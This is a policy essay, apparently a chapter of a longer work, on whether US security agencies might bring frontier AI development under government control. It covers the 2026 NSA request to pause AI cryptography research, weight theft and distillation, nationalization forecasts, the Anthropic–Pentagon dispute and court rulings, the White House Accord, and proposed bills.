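Even a pooled project might not go as far as the uranium project, which the Army took over. Its managers would not have to design plants while the research was going on, because the data centers would already exist and could run any developer's software. They could give one company most of the computing for six months, judge the result, and reassign the chips to another company if they didn't like it. The Navy likewise paid for the proximity fuzes and left their design to Tuve's laboratory.

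## Could secrecy or military value bring AI development under military management?

Most of what the Army had to hide in the bomb project came from its plants. The secrets of frontier AI are more like those of a laboratory. They are the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods researchers used to produce them. In late 2026 the US government tried to control one narrow use of these models, finding weaknesses in encryption, by asking the companies to stop.

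### The NSA's request

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge digital signatures, and by 2026 AI models were good enough at mathematics to look for one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes two attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

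The companies did not publish what they found next. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They reported this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests AI models, and to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and a general or an admiral normally heads it.

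The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's research had stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all three companies had complied.

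The official statements don't mention the pause. On December 2 the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

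| Measure | Where it stood by December 7, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI research on cryptography | The NSA asked, and anonymous sources say three companies complied | Geo News |
| Confining further work to a small team in contact with the NSA | The NSA asked, and no company has said that it agreed | Faisal |
| Restricting access to the findings and withholding the methods | Both companies say they have done this | Anthropic |
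| Stopping models from helping to develop new attacks | Both companies say they are adding safeguards | Anthropic |
| Security clearances for sensitive cryptography work | The NSA has shared a proposal with companies | Geo News |
| A first look for the NSA at significant findings | The NSA is considering it | Geo News |

None of these accounts mentions a legal order, so everything the companies did was formally voluntary. It is less clear how free they were to refuse. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares this to "a secret regulatory regime," though he doesn't name the models or give reasons. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model will hesitate to refuse the NSA.

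Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. But he also called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his remarks don't show that he would accept the same rule for the rest of OpenAI's research.

Binding rules would be a bigger step. Reuters could not find out whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements or who would enforce them. Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has made information about nuclear weapons secret no matter who produces it, but no such law covers cryptography. In the 1990s the government tried to control strong encryption programs and eventually gave up.

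Under the proposed rules, a military agency would decide who may know about one subject, which was part of Groves's job. The agency would not choose which models Anthropic trains or in what order. So far the episode looks most like February 1942, when Conant borrowed an intelligence officer from the Army for Berkeley and the OSRD kept control of the project.

### The argument against a pause

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) the day after the Times story. She accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing a weakness while others still need time to fix it, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have spent decades trying and failing to break it, so stopping them leaves everyone less sure of what is safe. She also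 doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Her company sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the subject, but many cryptographers with no such stake would say the same about open testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that their recent pause in such research was not voluntary. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

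The risk of theft supports the NSA's side. VandeHei reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If Chinese researchers are more likely to steal an attack than to find one, not developing it protects people for a while.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, up to about seven months after their statement. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to codebreaking, Chinese researchers could catch up before the two companies finish, and most organizations will take longer. But the estimates are for models in general, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their findings depended on unreleased models or on the mathematicians using them.

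Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of research to the pause, at a time when defenders want to know which ciphers are weak. Clearances would also be a problem because many of the companies' experts are foreign. One source said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it.

### Can the companies keep other states out?

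Someone who copies a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model without paying for its training. Harris and Harris (2025), whose company, Gladstone AI, works with American security agencies, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* that US developers could not prevent such theft. They interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data center builders, and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory.

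The report's most specific evidence came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two weaknesses in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy them out unnoticed. The researcher said that staff had reported both, that nobody fixed them for months, and that he still didn't know whether they had been fixed. Another researcher, at a laboratory the report doesn't name, said people there joked that it was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on all its work.

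Almost all the sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the report, so outsiders can't check most of it. A few of their examples are public, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. "Almost certainly" is a guess by people whose job is to expect spies. But Lansdale's visit to Berkeley in 1942 showed that a laboratory's security can be as bad as outsiders fear.

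*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the policy research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and describes five levels of protection. The top level is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make a theft their priority. RAND thought reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

The companies have made more modest claims about their security than critics sometimes suggest. When Anthropic raised its security for a new model in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because model weights are such large files, these limits mean a thief would need a long time to get them out. But Anthropic's safety policy at the time did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. In the December 2026 statement, Anthropic said only that it and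 OpenAI had "tightened security around our most capable models," without saying how or against whom.

The companies and their critics agreed, at least in 2025, that a determined state could probably get past the laboratories' defenses. They disagree about how much this matters and who should deal with it. Harris and Harris recommend that the NSA test those defenses and share intelligence about threats. They also want faster security clearances for staff, including foreign researchers. These measures resemble what Army intelligence did for the bomb project, and the government could adopt them without putting an officer in charge of a laboratory.

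Harris and Harris considered a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. Most of the specialists they asked, including government officials, thought the government would manage such a project badly from day to day. They concluded that if one department oversaw it, this would probably have to be the Energy Department, a civilian agency. The department would supervise the project, mainly its security, its control of the AI and its chain of command. They also warned that tight security slows research, and that falling behind would be as bad as having the technology stolen. Groves likewise accepted a security risk to avoid delay when he cleared Oppenheimer.

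In China, the AI developer DeepSeek came under tighter control without a military takeover and remained a private company. According to reports that Harris and Harris cite, it made some employees hand in their passports because they knew trade or state secrets, and local officials warned off recruiters.

### Copying a model by talking to it

Better guards would do little to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and collects the replies, so it never needs the weights. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale," according to The Next Web. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, but distillation is common and not itself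 illegal.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Each account serves the interests of the people who gave it, and neither included a measurement.

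Customers can distill a model by collecting its answers and using them to train another model. The company can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but customers can still collect the answers it sells them. The Manhattan District did not have this problem because it sold nothing. A government that wanted to stop distillation completely would have to keep the best models off the market.

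### How much is there to lock away?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. By comparison, the Soviet Union, helped by excellent spies, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

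A secret that lasts three months is much less valuable than one that lasts four years. The government would have to stop the companies' sales and accept slower research to give the country a three-month advantage.

The methods are even harder to keep secret than the weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea might let a rival train a model with a tenth of the computing, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Researchers take such ideas with them when they move to other companies or start new ones. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for example. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. Ideas also come from outside. DeepSeek published three techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, cut the computing it needed by more than a factor of ten.

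Harris and Harris advise the US government to assume that China already knows every training secret the American laboratories have. If it does, those secrets haven't been enough to put it ahead. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that American export controls on chips are the main limit on Chinese progress. His statement suggests that controlling hardware slows China more than protecting ideas does, though he had an obvious interest in making it.

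The argument from the three-month gap has two weaknesses. Raschka compared models on the market, and the companies have better ones that they haven't released, so the true lead is longer. The size of the gap is also partly a result of openness. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, withdrawing American models from sale would widen the gap, perhaps by a lot. Someone who wants secrecy can fairly say that the lead is only three months because nobody protects it. But nobody could find out whether this is true without first withdrawing the models.

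### Decisive or supplementary?

Conant asked whether the bomb would decide the war or only add to other weapons, and the same question applies to AI. People who want the government to control AI development usually expect AI to be decisive. Harris and Harris expect superintelligence to bring a "decisive, and possibly permanent strategic advantage" to whoever controls it first. A former cyber operator told them it would be "a weapon for all intents and purposes."

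Today's models are closer to radar, which the services bought as a finished product while the OSRD kept the research. AI has far more uses than radar had, and most of its customers are civilians. The military can buy a better model for intelligence work from a company that has already spread the cost over millions of other users.

Breaking encryption comes closer to a decisive capability, but a break loses much of its value once an enemy learns of it and replaces the cipher, so a state that wants to exploit one has to keep it secret. The NSA did the reverse in December when it told everyone to change their cryptography. It may have had no usable break to protect, and rumors were already circulating online. According to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and codes built into some hardware are difficult to update, so a break would keep some value after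 the warning. Even so, the agency treated the discovery mainly as something to defend against.

Companies can also hold back a specific skill without giving up the market. In September 2026, when OpenAI was about to release its Astra model, it said that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The safeguards on cryptography are the same kind of measure. People will find ways around them, but customers who want help with code or contracts lose almost nothing.

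Secrecy would justify giving up commercial sales only for a capability that a company can't remove without ruining the product. The most likely example is the ability to do AI research with little human help, well enough that whoever has it pulls further ahead every month. Customers would use much the same skill to write software or run experiments, so a company that withheld it would have little left to sell. Anyone who rented the model could use it to build a rival. A short lead would also start to matter, because three months of research might produce as much progress as a year or more did before.

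The clearest sign would be a developer that kept its best model for its own research and went on selling a weaker one long after competitors had caught up with it. That would mean the company expected to gain more from using its best model than from selling it. A single delayed release would prove little, since safety tests, high running costs or a government request could explain it. The gap between the best models and the best open-weight models would also have to widen by more than tighter chip controls could explain. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were still only about three months behind, and the leading companies were still competing to release new models.

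If that changed and the government barred the sale of the best models, private investors would also lose much of their reason to fund them. To address this, Harris and Harris suggested letting investors profit from whatever a national project could safely sell. Older models might bring in a good deal of money. But the government would be the main customer for the newest ones and would probably have to pay for much of the work, as it did for uranium.

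## Who expects a government takeover of AI, and how far has Washington gone?

People mean different things when they predict a government takeover of AI. Some expect the state to buy the companies, and others expect a merged national laboratory. A third group thinks the companies will stay private but gradually lose the ability to refuse Washington. Each prediction depends on a different trigger, so each has to be checked separately against events since 2024.

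### A government project by 2028

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave superintelligence to a startup once they understood how powerful the models were. He pictured AI laboratories and cloud providers joining a venture more or less voluntarily, rather than being bought by the state. The national security agencies would in effect control the venture, and the leading researchers would move to a secure site.

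Washington was not moving to take over AI in 2024. Aschenbrenner compared this to the uranium committee of 1939, which started slowly on $6,000, but the comparison supports only part of his forecast. Bush accepted in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, yet the project stayed civilian until it had to build plants. AI companies are already building their own data centers, so officials could become as convinced about AI as Bush was about uranium and still see no reason to take over.

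Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. In December 2026 there was no merged venture, and the leading companies were still competing. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast is the NSA's request to pause cryptography research, which suggests that one alarming capability can bring intelligence officials into a company's research decisions.

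In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission was responding to the race with China rather than to any particular advance in AI.

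Apart from the name, the commission's proposal had little in common with the Manhattan District. It asked for multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies and a DX rating, which would put their supply orders ahead of others. That would be contract mobilization with better funding and priority for supplies. Two years later, the main AI bills in Congress were about regulation. The closest program to the commission's proposal was the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which was also compared to the Manhattan Project but had a tiny fraction of the money.

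### Control without ownership

In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis instead forecast "soft nationalization," in which the government adds controls as its security worries grow and takes ownership only as a last resort. They argued that the companies are too big to buy and that their AI work is too closely tied to the rest of their business. American politicians also tend to trust private competition. Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of measures the government might use, including direct control over a company's daily operations.

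These are good reasons to doubt that the state will buy Google, but the Army ran the bomb project without buying DuPont or Columbia University. Managing a company's work costs much less than owning the company. Cheng and Katzke's own list includes daily control, so a Manhattan District for AI could count as soft nationalization, which makes their forecast hard to prove wrong. Their forecast also depends on how alarmed the government becomes. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was close and would decide the balance of power, they would probably find a way around the legal and financial obstacles.

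So far their forecast fits events best. They expected Washington to avoid slowing American AI research, except perhaps where a narrow capability carried a lot of risk and little advantage. The NSA's request falls under that exception. The President's decision in February 2026 to ban one of the leading developers from all federal work is the one event that doesn't fit.

### Arguments against a single project

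In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) A state that saw a competitor close to superintelligence would fear permanent domination, or an AI nobody could control. It would have good reason to act first by hacking the training run or, in the worst case, bombing the data centers. They expected this threat to deter everyone from attempting such a project, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear war. They also doubted that anyone could hide a project of that size, whereas Germany never learned of the bomb project.

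No government has announced a project like this, so nobody has tested the prediction. The argument also applies largely to private companies. If China would sabotage an American government project on the verge of superintelligence, it would have much the same reason to sabotage a company in that position. A government project might still be more provocative, because a company can say that it is making a product.

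In December 2024 Forethought, a research organization, compared having one Western AI project with having several, and tentatively recommended against a merger. It argued that a single project would end the race among Western companies but might speed up the race with China, and that it wasn't clear one project would be harder to steal from. Its main worry was the power of whoever ran the only project, since they would have no competitor to hold them back. Forethought was giving advice, not a forecast, but the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon bears on that worry. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers, and the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Neither could have walked away so easily if there had been only one project.

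### What Anthropic would not sign

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, which is mostly undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

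Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

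In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which had begun to call itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

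Hegseth thought a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. His officials also doubted that they could rely on Anthropic in a crisis. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president on January 3. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working when needed. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude.

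### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

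Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label would treat it as a danger. The Act's priority orders also exist mainly to get goods sooner, but the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to change the terms of use.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that depended on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth then announced the label and went further, forbidding any company that did business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon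 for up to six months. He formally made the designation on March 3 under two different laws.

The negotiations continued anyway. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" and attached new contract language. Two days earlier he had written the four-page memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the agencies that began using it.

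Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. He chose to stop buying from Anthropic, which gave the Pentagon less influence over the company's models than it had as a customer. The Pentagon had alternatives, because in May it made agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

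Groves was in a weaker position in 1943. When leading physicists refused to join Los Alamos as officers, he had no equally good physicists to replace them, so he let them come as civilians.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under one of the two laws. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

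Lin ruled for Anthropic in the other case on August 27. The law at issue in her case targets adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found no evidence that Anthropic could do so, because a model doesn't change after delivery and the company could not then alter it or shut it down. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and cited a lack of trust instead. Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, and that this violated the First Amendment. She struck down the designation under that law, and Reuters reported that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors. She said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

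On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. A 2018 procurement law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that motive was irrelevant. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but rejected its claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

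The two rulings also consider different versions of Claude. Lin considered the copy the Pentagon already had. The D.C. Circuit considered the next version, which Anthropic would train and could shape however it liked, and observed that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber." The military wants new models every few months, more often than a plutonium pile needed replacing, so it depends on the developer's future choices as well as on the product it has already bought. That gives the Pentagon a reason to want a say in how a company trains its models, even if it doesn't want to own the company.

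Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" in the law meant deceptive and subversive acts, not an open refusal in a negotiation. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. If she is right, the label could give Hegseth some of what he wanted from the Defense Production Act, since the other companies have seen what refusal costs. Anthropic put the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

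Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would threaten every defense contractor.

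The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

### The Accord and its deadlines

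Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic signed an agreement with President Trump, who had said in February that the government would never do business with the company again. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the Accord doesn't apply only to some future system.)

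The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) lists four goals with deadlines. By December 31 each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

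Companies face no penalty for missing these dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. They also choose their own auditors, so the Accord puts no government inspector inside a laboratory. It does bring the intelligence agencies closer to AI oversight, because Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He is a civilian, and the reported terms don't let him tell a company what to build.

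The government also sees some models before the public does. In June Trump signed an order asking companies for early access, after an earlier draft had met resistance. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish the framework it uses for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell how much pressure a voluntary review involves. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which suggests the pressure can be strong.

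### The bills in Congress

On December 4, the AI policy publication Transformer compared the three main bills on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest on standards, since it sets no binding federal safety rules.
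- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models did to third parties without anyone intending it. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

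Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would involve Washington most in the companies' work. An evaluator based in a laboratory would learn about a model while the company was still training it, and a limit on the growth of capabilities would affect what the company did next. These powers would let a regulator stop or slow a project, but Groves also decided which plants to build and in what order, and none of the bills would give a regulator that job. The SAFE AI Act's regulator would also be civilian. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

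### Steps from purchase to command

| Step | What the government does | How far it had gone by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buys finished models | Routine, including for classified networks |
| Terms of use | Insists on using what it buys for any lawful purpose | Required in the Pentagon's AI contracts since January; Anthropic refused |
| Exclusion | Bars a company that refuses its terms | In force against Anthropic under one law, struck down under another |
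| Voluntary oversight | Asks for early access, audits and internal controls | Under way with six companies, without penalties |
| Binding oversight | Puts evaluators in companies and can block a release | Proposed in Congress |
| Compelled supply | Orders a company to provide a model on the government's terms | Threatened against Anthropic in February, never used |
| Direction of research | Decides what a company may or must study | One formally voluntary request, to pause cryptography work |
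| Command | An officer chooses the models, their order, the staff and who may know | Not started |

Washington has not taken these steps in order. Hegseth threatened to compel supply and then settled for exclusion, which is far short of command. The NSA asked for influence over research, a power that the Commerce Department's proposed regulator might never have.

Most of these measures let officials refuse, inspect or stop something. The exceptions are purchasing, which the government has always done, and compelled supply, which would give it a model that already exists. To command AI development, the government would have to decide what research to do, and it would need people in the laboratory willing to do it.

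### Would the staff stay?

The writer jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, thinks many of them would not. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard assumes that a determined government can always find the legal power it wants, and asks what would be left of the company afterward.

The scenario begins with a dispute like Anthropic's, and the government wins access to an existing model. Within a few months better models are on sale, so it demands the newest one. This version refuses some military requests because of how the company trained it, which no contract can change. The government therefore has to make the company train a different model. At this point it is directing research, and the costs begin:

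1. Employees stop working late, communicate more formally and protect themselves with paperwork. The new model takes twice as long as usual.
2. A few senior researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. The company has to reorganize around the gaps.
3. Investors start to price in political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered.
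4. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work, and the security clearances divide the staff.
5. Customers leave for better products, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

The argument depends on these employees being unusual. Many core researchers are already rich, and they can change employers freely in California. Much of what they know about training a model is not written down. When the essay was written, Meta had hired top researchers from rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up. The physicists of 1943 had much less freedom to leave war work.

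jhallard calls the scenario simplified and its details invented, and the real dispute has gone differently. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars of business, but it announced Mythos within six weeks of the ban and trained models that advanced the frontier later in the year. This is only a weak test, because nobody ordered its researchers to do anything. The Pentagon barred the product and left the laboratory alone.

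Anthropic's competitors offer a better sign of how staff might react. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket at Clearinghouse. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. A government that moved its work to a more willing company might therefore meet some of the same objections there, though signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

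The government could also avoid confronting reluctant researchers by backing a willing company and steering chips toward it, an option jhallard also considers. The Pentagon did something similar when it replaced Claude. This would work best if several companies were close to the frontier, as they were in 2026, and badly if one reluctant company had pulled well ahead, which is also when the government would most want control.

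A war would change researchers' attitudes. The scientists who refused Army rank still accepted the fences and censorship at Los Alamos, largely because they feared a German bomb. AI researchers who would resign over a contract clause in peacetime might accept far tighter restrictions after an attack on the United States or Taiwan.

AI could weaken the staff's leverage. If models did most of the research, the government could run a laboratory with fewer willing people, and resignations would hurt less. The government would also have the most reason to take control of a company with such models. The officer in charge would still need a few experts to judge the models' research, as Groves needed Conant and Tolman for the physics.
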